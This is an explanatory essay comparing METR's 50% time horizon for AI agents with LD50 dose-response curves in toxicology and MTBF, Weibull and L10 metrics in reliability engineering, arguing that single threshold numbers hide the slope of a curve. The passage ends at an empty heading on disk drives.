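# What half-lives, 50% time horizons and other threshold metrics hide about AI reliability

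## What is a 50% threshold, and what curve does it come from?

A threshold metric is a single number that marks where a curve crosses a chosen level. For example, the half-life of a radioactive isotope is the time after which half of its atoms remain, and the LD50 in toxicology is the dose expected to kill half of a group of test animals. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced a similar number for AI agents, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. An agent is a language model plus the software, known as a scaffold, that lets it run commands and see the results. METR's chart of horizons against release dates has circulated widely. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information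 that by November 2026 the strongest agents could finish tasks of about a working week.

Each of these numbers comes from a curve. Researchers measure or fit the curve, choose a height, and report the position where the curve reaches that height.

### Curves and the points on them

The simplest such curve is the survival function. If a thousand light bulbs are switched on together, the survival function S(t) is the share that lasts longer than t. It starts at 1 and can only fall, because dead bulbs do not come back. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. It equals the steepness of the curve's fall divided by its height, or −S′(t)/S(t). If the hazard rate is constant, the same fraction of the remaining bulbs fails in every equal stretch of time. The half-life then describes the entire curve, with half the bulbs left after one half-life, a quarter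 after two, and an eighth after three.

A quantile is the time at which the curve S(t) reaches a given share. The median lifetime, for example, is the t for which S(t) = 0.5. A threshold metric is a quantile in this sense, so it fixes only one point of a curve.

A buyer who knows only the median lifetime of a batch of bulbs can't work out how many will fail early or how many will last much longer. Suppose two batches both have a median of 1,000 hours. In the first, the hazard rate is constant, and about 7% of the bulbs fail in the first 100 hours. In the second, the bulbs wear out, with a hazard rate that grows as the square of their age, and fewer than one in a thousand fail in that time. But at 2,000 hours, a quarter of the first batch still works, compared with 0.4% of the second.

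For AI agents, the curve is the success curve, which plots the probability that an agent completes a task against human time, the time a skilled person takes to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon formally. For tasks drawn from some distribution, let p(t) be the agent's average success rate on tasks whose human time is t. The horizon at level q is the human time at which p(t) = q. Unlike with a survival function, we have to assume that p falls steadily as t grows, because otherwise the agent might succeed half the time at several different task lengths.

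A deeper difference is that a survival function follows the same bulbs as they age, while a success curve compares tasks of different lengths and doesn't record when during a task the agent went wrong. Reading a success curve as an agent's survival through a task, with its own hazard rate, therefore requires a further assumption about how failure happens.

### From a set of tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out METR's procedure, which begins with a suite of tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, and version 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 (METR, 2026). According to METR's (2026) research note on modelling assumptions, the newer suite consists of 66 "software atomic actions", which are single steps lasting seconds; 157 tasks from HCAST, a collection of mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity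 problems; and five research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, each rated at eight hours.

The tasks range from seconds to hours of work for a person. At the low end, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out the rules that turn one data format into another, and writing a script to apply them, takes 56 minutes. In an eight-hour task, the agent has to write custom GPU code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program scores every answer, so the suite includes only tasks with checkable results.

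Next, METR measures human time. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. If three people need one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author of the paper, says METR chose the geometric mean because some people take far longer than others and it did not want them to dominate the estimate.

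Excluding failed human attempts is more contentious. Kwa and colleagues argue that many contractors failed for reasons that are irrelevant to an AI. Some lacked the expertise, some may have got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on. But they acknowledge that excluding failures makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because often fewer than half of the human attempts at those tasks succeeded.

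Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have no usable human timing and rely on an expert's estimate instead. The shortage is worst among the longest tasks. METR had timed human runs for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that the later fit treats all these human times, measured or estimated, as exact.

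A task's length also depends on which skilled person does it. The contractors start each task with no prior knowledge of it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, one that a maintainer had fixed in 5 minutes took a contractor 81 minutes. So an eight-hour task is one that takes a capable freelancer eight hours on the first day, and it might take someone who knows the code much less time.

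The agents then attempt the tasks. The original paper describes eight runs per agent and task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its measurements, describes six. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail. If a task yields a graded score, METR sets a pass mark meant to match human performance. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The calculation does not use the time the agent took.

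The last step is the fit. For each agent separately, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when human time is on a logarithmic scale:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are two numbers fitted for each agent to make its observed passes and fails as probable as possible. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of the size of its family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit.

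When t equals h, the formula gives one half whatever β is. So h is the 50% time horizon. For any other success level p, solving the equation for t gives

horizon at level p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

and β no longer drops out. This second number is the slope, and odds are the easiest way to get a feel for it. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of human time divides the odds by 2^β. With a β of 1, a task twice as long has half the odds. Strict exponential decay has no such parameter, a contrast that *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) draws: METR's curve is more flexible and pays for that with one more number to estimate per agent. (Anyone comparing published slopes should check the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian write the same model in base 2, which makes β smaller by a factor of about 0.69.)

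METR adapted this method from item response theory, the statistics of educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together from the answers. Kwa and colleagues replaced the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time, which gives the result a unit people understand. This assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by estimating difficulty from the agents' own results, and found that it holds fairly well over most of the range. Between 2 and 30 minutes, though, difficulty hardly rises, and the logistic curve does not capture this plateau.

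A horizon is therefore a reading from a fitted curve, and the raw success rates near that length can be quite different from 50%. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post critical of the measure, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures pulled the curve down.

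Easy tasks also affect the curve, and doing better on them can lower the 50% horizon. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR took the data for a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on very short tasks had made the original curve shallow, so it fell to 50% only at longer task lengths. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper. The curve has only two parameters for the whole range of task lengths, so changing the data at one end also moves the curve at the other. For the same reason, one of the paper's main authors warns in a January 2026 note for METR that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% estimate.

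### Whose hours they are

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work alone. The January note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that the agents complete, so an agent may finish an eight-hour task in a fraction of a working day. If an agent runs all night on a task that takes a person twenty minutes, that is not evidence that it can do long tasks.

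METR wants a long task to be serial, meaning that each step depends on what came before, as when debugging a system where every repair exposes another fault. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

The misreading has persisted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's newest update and adds much longer tasks to the suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review said in its coverage that people had often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex.

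### Two agents

Suppose METR's procedure gives h = 8 hours and β = 0.6 for an imaginary agent A, and h = 4 hours and β = 1.2 for an imaginary agent B. On a chart of 50% horizons, A looks twice as good as B.

At 80% the term (1/p − 1) is one quarter, so A's horizon is 8 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 48 minutes, and B's is 4 × (1/4)^(1/1.2) hours, or about 76 minutes. At 95%, in the tail of the curve where failure is rare, A's horizon is about 3.5 minutes and B's is about 21 minutes. A's horizon there is about a sixth of B's, although its 50% horizon is twice as long.

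| Human time of the task | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 78% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 70% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 30% |
| 32 hours | 30% | 8% |

The curves cross at two hours, where both agents succeed about 70% of the time. A has even odds of success at 8 hours, and halving the task length twice, to 2 hours, multiplies its odds by 2^0.6 each time. B has even odds at 4 hours and needs only one halving, which multiplies its odds by 2^1.2, so both agents end up with the same odds. B is the better agent on tasks shorter than two hours and A is better on longer ones, but you can't tell this from their 50% horizons alone.

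A's shallow slope is close to a real one. METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten, the same as A's. The agents in the original paper had steeper curves, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The formula gives a β between about 0.8 and 1 for those agents.

It is harder to say whether real agents trade places as A and B do. When METR tested its fits on families of tasks that it had held back, using one common slope for all agents predicted best, and Nguyen and Fithian found much the same. Curves with a common slope never cross, so whichever agent leads at 50% leads at every level. This does not prove that all agents share a slope, and METR thinks that, with so few tasks, the noise from estimating separate slopes outweighs the benefit. But a crossing between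 two published curves may be an accident of the fit. Even if every agent has the same β, there is still a distance between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons, and nobody can work it out from h alone.

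## Why did toxicology adopt the LD50, and what did it add later?

Toxicologists met the problem of the two agents about a century ago. In the 1920s, manufacturers could not make several important drugs, including insulin, in a chemically pure form. The weight of a dose therefore did not show its strength, so they measured the strength of each batch by its effect on animals. J. W. Trevan, a pharmacologist at the Wellcome laboratories, tested insulin this way. Gaddum (1957) recounts in *John William Trevan. 1887-1956* that some batches Trevan had passed failed at the National Institute for Medical Research. Trevan later decided that neither laboratory had done an adequate test, and spent several weekends learning statistics from an old encyclopaedia.

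When Trevan published *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (1927), the usual measure was the "minimal lethal dose", which was supposed to be just enough to kill, while slightly smaller doses killed nothing. Trevan showed that no such dose exists, because animals of the same species differ in how much they can tolerate. When he injected mice with cocaine, about one in ten died at 0.38 mg per 20 grams of body weight and half died at 0.49 mg, but a few would still have survived 0.8 mg. The dose that killed practically every mouse was 3.85 times the dose that killed an occasional one. For dysentery toxin the ratio was about 20, and some authors used "minimal lethal dose" for the lower dose while others used it for the higher. Trevan proposed dropping the term and stating toxicity as the median lethal dose (LD50), with LD25, LD75 and so on for other shares.

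### Why the middle

Suppose an experimenter gives 30 mice an unknown dose of cocaine and 15 die. By Trevan's calculation, the dose was almost certainly between 0.43 and 0.58 mg, or within roughly 15% of the best estimate. If all 30 die, the experimenter learns only that the dose was above a certain level.

The 50% dose is the easiest to estimate precisely. This is usually explained by the dose-response curve being steepest in the middle, but the precision also depends on the noise in the number of deaths. If each of n animals dies with probability p, the number of deaths has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. The error in the estimated dose depends on this noise divided by the steepness of the curve, and it grows towards the ends because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. If the curve follows a normal distribution in the logarithm of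 dose, with a known spread, estimating the 1% dose as precisely as the 50% dose takes about nine times as many animals. The 0.1% dose takes more than fifty times as many.

This argument favours the middle of the curve rather than exactly 50%. In Trevan's cocaine data, the error was about the same anywhere between 20% and 60% mortality. The median also had a practical advantage, because an experimenter can find it by trial without mapping the rest of the curve.

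One point was also enough for Trevan's purpose, which was to compare batches of the same drug. He tested insulin by counting the mice that had convulsions. On one occasion, the dose that made half of them convulse was 54% higher than usual, and so was the dose that made 30% convulse. The curve had moved sideways without changing shape. Different samples of insulin also gave curves of the same shape, so the ratio between the doses needed from two samples was the same at the 50% point as at every other point.

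Trevan thought the midpoint was an incomplete description of a drug. He called the whole curve the drug's "characteristic" and measured its slope with K, the percentage increase in dose that adds one percentage point of mortality near the middle. K was about 0.3 for diphtheria toxin in guinea pigs and nearly 1 for insulin in mice. A larger K means a shallower curve, which takes more animals to estimate even the midpoint precisely. By his formula, comparing two samples to within 10% takes about 47 animals per sample for the toxin and about 420 for insulin.

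### The probit model and its slope

In the 1927 data, the doses needed to kill individual mice had a lopsided distribution, with a long tail of resistant animals. Four years later, while testing antimony compounds, Trevan found that plotting the logarithm of the dose removed most of the lopsidedness and made the curves look like cumulative normal distributions. Gaddum notes that much of probit analysis is based on this finding. Chester Bliss, an American biologist, named the method and developed a working procedure for it in the mid-1930s.

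The model assumes that each animal has a tolerance, the dose just sufficient to kill it, and that the logarithms of these tolerances follow a normal distribution. Then

share killed = Φ((log₁₀ d − log₁₀ LD50)/σ)

where d is the dose, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of tolerances. Applying the inverse of Φ to the share killed turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line with slope 1/σ. Bliss measured its height in "probits", short for probability units, and before computers a straight line was far easier to fit. METR's success curve has the same structure, with a logistic function in place of Φ and β doing the job of 1/σ.

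Suppose substance X has an LD50 of 100 mg per kilogram of body weight and a spread of 0.5, and substance Y has an LD50 of 80 mg per kilogram and a spread of 0.1.

| Share killed | Dose of X (mg/kg) | Dose of Y (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 47 |
| 10% | 23 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 80 |
| 99% | 1,460 | 137 |

X is more dangerous than Y in small accidental exposures, even though Y is more toxic by LD50. At 20 mg/kg, X kills 8% of animals and Y kills about one in a billion. At 47 mg/kg, X kills about a quarter of them and Y kills 1%.

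Regulations based on the LD50 could not distinguish X from Y. Carstensen, Knudsen and Meyer describe the European rules that took effect in September 1981, which classed a chemical as very toxic if its LD50 was below 25 mg/kg, toxic if below 200 and harmful if below 2,000. X and Y would both have been classed as toxic. Trevan had introduced the LD50 to compare batches that shared a curve, but regulators were using it to rank thousands of substances with different curves.

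### Adding a second curve

A drug has at least two dose-response curves, one for the effect doctors want and one for harm. The therapeutic index, LD50/ED50, compares their midpoints. The ED50 is the dose that produces the wanted effect in half the animals. Both numbers are relatively easy to measure, but their ratio doesn't reflect how steep either curve is.

Suppose drugs X and Y each have an ED50 of 10 mg/kg with a spread of 0.2. X has a therapeutic index of 10 and Y has an index of 8, so X looks slightly safer by that measure. Both drugs work in 99% of animals at a dose of about 29 mg/kg. At that dose, X kills 14% of them and Y kills about six in a million.

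The stricter ratio LD1/ED99, which pharmacologists call the certain safety factor, shows the difference. It is 0.24 for X and 1.6 for Y. A value below 1 means the dose needed to treat nearly every animal is higher than the dose that kills one in a hundred. But calculating the ratio requires two points from the tails, and Trevan's arithmetic shows that measuring each one takes many more animals than measuring the median.

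### The benchmark dose

For chemicals in food and water, regulators want a dose that harms almost nobody. For decades they set it without fitting a curve, by dividing the highest tested dose that had produced no significant effect (the no-observed-effect level) by a safety factor, commonly 100.

Crump (1984), in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*, criticized this method. The no-effect level has to be one of the doses the experimenter chose, and it takes almost no account of how steeply the response rises above it. Small studies are also more likely to miss an effect, which can make the no-effect level too high. In one of Crump's examples, treated rats have more liver fat than controls. With 100 rats in each group, the difference is significant at the 1% level. With 25, the same difference is not significant even at the 10% level, so the smaller study could report the dose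 as harmless. Crump thought the factor of 100 had probably caught on because it seemed reasonable, and partly because people count in tens.

A fixed safety factor also gives different amounts of protection for different substances. Hattis (1999) estimated that, for the median chemical, a tenfold cut from a dose that affects 5% of people would still affect slightly less than one in ten thousand, assuming that human sensitivity follows a log-normal distribution out to the extreme tails. After the same cut, X would still kill about one person in 7,500, Y would kill practically no one, and a substance with a spread of 1 would kill about four in a thousand.

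Crump's alternative was the benchmark dose. The analyst fits a curve to all the data and chooses a small increase in harm, such as 1% or 10%. For effects that are either present or absent, this increase is usually measured as the extra risk, (P(d) − P(0))/(1 − P(0)), where P(d) is the share affected at dose d and P(0) is the share affected without exposure. The analyst then estimates the dose that produces this increase and takes the lower end of its confidence interval. Using more animals usually narrows the interval and raises the permitted dose, so companies are no longer penalized for paying for a careful study.

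The benchmark dose is also a threshold metric, but unlike the LD50 it accounts for uncertainty and sits towards the harmless end of the curve, which is the part regulators care about. The 10% level is a compromise, low enough to be relevant but high enough to measure in an ordinary experiment. Other regulators have moved in the same direction. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2023) treats the part of the curve below the LD10 as the most important, because any larger effect would immediately raise a concern of high risk.

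### Below the data

The benchmark dose is set near the lowest effect that an experiment can detect. For cancer in particular, regulators have often wanted to find doses with much smaller risks. A report for the Food Standards Agency, *Evaluation of empirical form of dose response*, describes early proposals for a "virtually safe dose", the dose at which the risk falls to an arbitrary, tiny level such as one in a hundred million. No experiment is large enough to observe such a risk, so the dose has to be estimated by extending a fitted curve.

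*Problems of Risk Estimation*, a 1980 National Academies chapter on drinking water, shows how much the estimated harm at low doses depends on the choice of curve. It fitted two S-shaped curves, one log-normal and one log-logistic, to data on rats fed TCDD, a dioxin that shrinks the thymus. At the acceptable daily intake, which was a hundredth of the no-effect dose, the log-normal curve gave an estimated loss of 0.0004% of thymus weight for male rats and the log-logistic curve gave 0.02%, fifty times as much. For female rats the figures were 0.19% and 0.87%.

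Even with a single type of curve, the estimated risk can be very uncertain. The same chapter fitted a log-logistic curve to brain lesions in rats fed hexachlorophene, a disinfectant. Only two of the six groups of rats had any lesions. The best estimate of the risk at the acceptable daily intake was about 3 in 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3 in 100 million to 9.5%.

Those comparisons fix the dose and compare the risks. A more recent assessment lets us fix the risk and compare the "safe" doses. *Safety of benzophenone to be used as flavouring*, a 2017 opinion of the European Food Safety Authority, fitted several curves to the incidence of abnormal tissue growth. The table below shows three of them. The AIC is a score for how well a curve fits, where lower is better and a difference of one point means little. The last column extends each published curve to an extra risk of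 one in a million, taking the benchmark as 10% extra risk. The assessors did not extend the curves that far.

| Curve | AIC | Benchmark dose | Its lower bound | One-in-a-million dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probit | 201.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| Log-logistic | 201.8 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 0.0025 |
| Weibull | 202.8 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.00005 |

The data give almost no reason to prefer one of these curves. At the benchmark, the highest dose is about one and a half times the lowest. At one in a million, it is more than three thousand times the lowest. Even the log-probit and log-logistic curves, which are hard to tell apart by eye, end up with "safe" doses that differ by a factor of about 65. (Fitted curves for AI agents also diverge when researchers extend them towards 99% success.)

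One response is to adopt a cautious default. According to the *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, most participants in a 2007 workshop favoured drawing a straight line from the observed range down to zero, unless there was enough evidence for something else. They argued that people vary in sensitivity and that a chemical often adds to existing disease and exposures. But a straight line is not always cautious. For *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice* (1981), Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik gave mice single doses of a carcinogen followed by a substance that promotes tumours. Cutting the carcinogen dose thirtyfold reduced the effect only threefold, so a straight line from the higher doses would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more.

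### Fewer animals and less of the curve

The classic LD50 test ended mainly because of concern for animal welfare. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines regulators in its member countries accept, adopted the test as Guideline 401 in 1981. In 1987 it cut the number of animals per test from 30 to 20. OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) describes the original guideline as scientifically sound and gives public concern about animal suffering as the reason for developing alternatives. The deletion of Guideline 401 took effect on 17 December 2002.

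The test also faced scientific objections unrelated to animal welfare. An LD50 varies with the animals' strain, age, sex and diet, the temperature, how they are caged and even the season, so beyond a certain point, using more animals makes the number more precise but not more reproducible. Critics in the early 1980s also argued that it was a poor guide to the lethal dose in humans or to the symptoms of poisoning. They thought a doctor treating an overdose would learn more from a close examination of the blood and organs of a few animals.

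Three tests replaced Guideline 401, as OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001) explains:

- Guideline 420, the fixed dose procedure, gives groups of animals one of a few set doses and looks for clear signs of poisoning instead of death. Draft guidance from NC3Rs (2022), a British centre that works to reduce animal testing, includes lethargy and a hunched posture among the signs. A test typically takes five to seven animals, of which one dies.
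- Guideline 423 doses three animals at a time and counts deaths. It uses seven animals on average, and two or three die.
- Guideline 425, the up-and-down procedure, doses one animal at a time. If the animal survives, the next one usually gets 3.2 times as much, and if it dies, the next one gets 3.2 times less. It uses six to nine animals, and two or three die.

This is a clear improvement for animal welfare, but mostly not for anyone interested in the shape of the dose-response curve. National regulators had asked for confidence intervals and slopes where possible, but Guidelines 420 and 423 normally produce only a range for the LD50. Guideline 425 produces an estimate with a confidence interval, which OECD's *Test No. 425* treats as necessary for the estimate to be meaningful. All three are likely to perform poorly when the slope is shallow. *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal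 Dose (LD50/LC50)* (Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues, 2021) criticizes current methods for providing no information on the dose-response relationship, although regulators still classify chemicals by LD50.

So few animals can't give a reliable slope, so Guideline 425 assumes a spread of 0.5 by default, the same as substance X. Someone who knew only that Y had an LD50 of 80 mg/kg and used that default would put its LD1 at 5.5 mg/kg, when the true figure is 47. This error is on the safe side, but for a substance whose real spread is wider than 0.5, the default would make low doses look safer than they are.

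### Doses and tasks

Much of this applies to AI agents. A pass or a fail is a yes-or-no result like a death, so by the same arithmetic the middle of a success curve takes the fewest trials to measure. Agents can also be compared by one number, as Trevan compared batches of insulin, if their success curves share a slope. The ratio between two agents' 50% horizons then holds at every other level of success.

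The analogy is weakest on the horizontal axis. An experimenter can set the dose as high or low as needed and measure it accurately. Nobody can set how long a task takes a human, and METR can only estimate that time once the task exists. Random errors in those estimates flatten the fitted curve, so part of a shallow slope may come from the errors rather than from the agent.

The variation also has a different source. Trevan's curve slopes because mice differ in how much cocaine they can tolerate, while every mouse at a given dose gets the same treatment. A success curve describes one agent attempting many tasks, and two tasks that each take a person an hour may have little else in common. Researchers can also run an agent on the same task again, but they can't retest a mouse that has died.

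Finally, a higher dose of cocaine makes a mouse more likely to die, but the time a task takes a person does not itself make an agent more likely to fail. A task may take a person a long time because it involves a lot of typing, the documentation is bad or the problem is hard, and an agent may have trouble with only one of these.

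## Why do engineers report more than an average life?

Reliability engineers study how long machines and their parts last, so the horizontal axis of their curves is running time. Their best-known summary number is the mean time between failures, or MTBF. To estimate it, testers add up the hours that all the units ran and divide by the number of failures. If 50 pumps run for 200 hours each and engineers repair four breakdowns along the way, the MTBF is 10,000/4, or 2,500 hours. (For something nobody repairs, such as a disk drive, the strict term is mean time to failure, or MTTF.)

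No pump in this test ran for more than 200 hours. The calculation treats 50 pumps running for 200 hours like one pump running for 10,000, which is only right if the hazard rate is constant, meaning that an old pump is just as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), the US Department of Defense normally assumes this, and also that a repair makes a machine as good as new. These assumptions make the statistics simple and the results easy to read. But replacing one worn part in a complicated machine leaves the other parts as old as before, so "as bad as old" is often more accurate.

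### What a million hours means

With a constant hazard rate, the share of units that survive to time t is e^(−t/MTBF). At t = MTBF this is 1/e, so only 37% of units last as long as the average life. *Exponential*, in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the median as 0.693 times the mean. The mean is higher because a few long-lived units pull it up.

Disk drive makers have often advertised an MTTF of 1,000,000 hours. That is 114 years, and eWeek's *Hard Disk MTBF* (2007) pointed out that hard drives had existed for only about 50. The figure is really a failure rate. A year has 8,760 hours, so a drive that runs all the time has about a 0.9% chance of failing in a year.

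The same calculation gives an even stranger figure for people. If one in 1,000 people aged 25 dies each year, dividing the years lived by the number of deaths gives an MTBF of 1,000 years. That figure fairly summarizes the risk at 25 but is useless for predicting anyone's lifespan.

Klein (2023) shows the calculation for the drives at Backblaze, a cloud storage company. In the second quarter of 2023, they ran for 21,408,175 drive-days and 1,339 failed, a rate of 2.28% a year. That equals an MTBF of about 384,000 hours, or 44 years, although each drive contributed about three months of data on average.

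### Three parts with the same median

If the hazard rate isn't constant, engineers most often use a curve that the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull published in 1939:

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here η is the age by which 63% of units have failed, and κ is the Weibull shape parameter. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it falls with age if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1. In terms of the median m, the same curve is S(t) = 2^(−(t/m)^κ).

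Suppose three parts all have a median life of 1,000 hours but different values of κ. The B10 life is the age by which 10% of a population of parts is expected to have failed. Solving S(t) = 0.9 for t gives a B10 life of m × 0.152^(1/κ).

| κ | Hazard rate | 99% survive to (hours) | B10 life (hours) | Median (hours) | Mean (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 0.2 | 23 | 1,000 | 4,160 |
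| 1 | constant | 14.5 | 152 | 1,000 | 1,440 |
| 3 | rising | 244 | 534 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

As with the two batches of light bulbs, the median does not distinguish these parts, and ranking them by mean life gives the wrong order for anyone worried about early failures. The part with κ = 0.5 has by far the longest mean life, because units that survive the dangerous first hours can last a very long time. But one in a hundred fails within about 13 minutes.

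The shape also determines whether a maintenance crew should replace a used part. Suppose a part has run for 500 hours and must last another 500. If κ is 3, the used part has a 55% chance of lasting that long and a new one has a 92% chance, so the crew should replace it. If κ is 0.5, the used part has an 82% chance and a new one has only a 61% chance, so the crew should keep it. If the hazard rate is constant, both have a 71% chance, so replacing the part would waste money.

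Even a moderate departure from κ = 1 matters over short periods. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* gives the example of car fuel pumps with a κ of 1.5 and an η of 8,000 hours. If drivers use them for 800 hours a year, about 30% fail within five years. A manufacturer that knew only the pumps' mean life, about 7,200 hours, and assumed a constant hazard rate would expect more than 10% to fail in the first year, but only about 3% do.

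### The bathtub curve

Many products have a hazard rate that falls, levels off and then rises, and engineers call its graph the bathtub curve. At first, units with manufacturing defects fail. Failures are then mostly accidents for a long, steady period, until the surviving units wear out. A single Weibull curve can't produce this shape because its hazard rate can't both fall and rise, so engineers use a different κ for each stage.

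A hazard rate can fall because individual units improve. Minitab's *Hazard functions in reliability analysis* mentions metals that harden with use. The rate can also fall without any unit improving, because weak units fail first and leave the strong ones behind, as the statistician Frank Proschan showed with aircraft data in 1963.

The MTBF applies to the flat middle of the bathtub curve. NIST reasonably defends its frequent use because most components and systems spend most of their lives there. But an MTBF reflects only the failure rate during that period and gives no information about how long the period lasts. A disk drive can therefore have an MTBF of 114 years and a design life of five. *Reliability terminology*, a guide from the chip maker Texas Instruments, notes that manufacturers rarely have enough short-term and long-term failure data to draw the whole curve for their products.

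### Why bearings have a B10 life

Ball-bearing makers rate their products by the B10 life, which they call L10. The practice goes back to Arvid Palmgren, an engineer at the Swedish company SKF. *Rolling-Bearing Service Life Based on Probable Cause for Removal*, a NASA tutorial by Zaretsky and Branzai (2017), includes a translation of his 1924 reasoning. Apparently identical bearings lasted very different times in the same test, so Palmgren had to decide whether his formula should give the shortest life, the longest or something in between. He chose the life that 90% of bearings exceed. He thought that a cost-effective design had to accept some early failures, and that the users of those few bearings would only need to replace the damaged part.

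L10 is still the basis of the international standard, ISO 281. ISO (2007) defines the basic rating life as the life associated with 90% reliability, given good steel, good manufacturing and conventional operating conditions.

Many machines need bearings that are more than 90% reliable. If an engine has seven bearings and each has a 90% chance of reaching a certain age, the chance that all seven reach it is 0.9^7, or 48%. The bearing-life standard therefore includes a factor for converting L10 to the life at a higher reliability. In the 1978 version, the factor for 99% was 0.21, according to *ISO 281:2007 bearing-life standard* (2010), an article in the trade magazine TLT. With that factor, a bearing with an L10 of 5,000 hours would have a 99% life of 1,050 hours.

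That factor depends on the assumed shape of the curve, since a Weibull curve gives 0.21 only if κ is about 1.5. With the κ of 1.1 that Zaretsky and Branzai use for aircraft bearings, the 99% life of the same bearing drops to about 590 hours. The ratio of median life to L10 also depends on κ. Maintenance World puts the median at about five times L10, which fits a κ of just under 1.2, while a κ of 1.5 would make it three and a half times.

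The operating conditions matter at least as much. Halving the load on a ball bearing multiplies its L10 by eight, so an L10 can't be interpreted without knowing the load. L10 also covers only metal fatigue, in which repeated stress cracks the surface. The standard excludes wear, corrosion and electrical erosion (ISO, 2007).

Fatigue was the right thing to measure when it caused most bearing failures. Steel has since improved enormously, but dirt and rust are as harmful as ever. Zaretsky and Branzai examined repair records for about 224,000 bearings from commercial aircraft engines and found that inspectors had rejected only 0.88% of them for fatigue. In older US Navy data, fatigue accounted for 3% or less of the bearings removed for a fault, and corrosion for 27%. Zaretsky and Branzai applied the Navy's proportions to a hypothetical bearing with an L10 of 5,000 hours and calculated that 10%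 of such bearings would be out of service after about 206 hours. The figure is rough because the Navy data did not include running times and they had to assume a κ of 1.1. A κ of 1.5 would give about 480 hours, still less than a tenth of the rating.

Manufacturers have also disagreed about how to adjust for conditions. The TLT article reports that three of them used an earlier version of the standard to calculate the life of the same bearing in the same application, and their answers ranged from 6,500 to 34,000 hours.

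### Missions

Military planners care whether a machine will get through a particular job. They can specify its mission reliability, which is the probability that it completes a mission of a stated length without a major failure. If the hazard rate is constant, this is equivalent to specifying the MTBF. For example, a 95% chance of completing a ten-hour mission requires an MTBF of 10/−ln(0.95), or about 195 hours.

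The National Research Council warns that the MTBF alone no longer determines mission reliability with any other curve. For example, three new machines could all have a mean life of 195 hours but different values of κ. If κ is 1, the chance of surviving ten hours is 95%, as required. If κ is 3, it is 99.99%. If κ is 0.5, it is 73%, so more than a quarter of the missions fail even though the machine meets its MTBF requirement exactly.

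Some failures don't depend on running time. A cruise missile has to launch, fly to its target, recognize it and detonate. Testers can estimate the risk of failure in flight by having aircraft carry missiles without live warheads for long periods, and use that to work out the reliability for short and long routes. But launching and detonating are one-off events, so they need separate trials that give a probability of success rather than a time to failure.

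The council also emphasizes that no system has a "single true mean time between failures". Machines of the same design fail more or less often depending on the stresses on them, how their owners use and maintain them, and which factory made them. A reliability figure from a test applies only to the conditions of that test, unless the testers have a model for extending it to other conditions.

### Disk drives in the field

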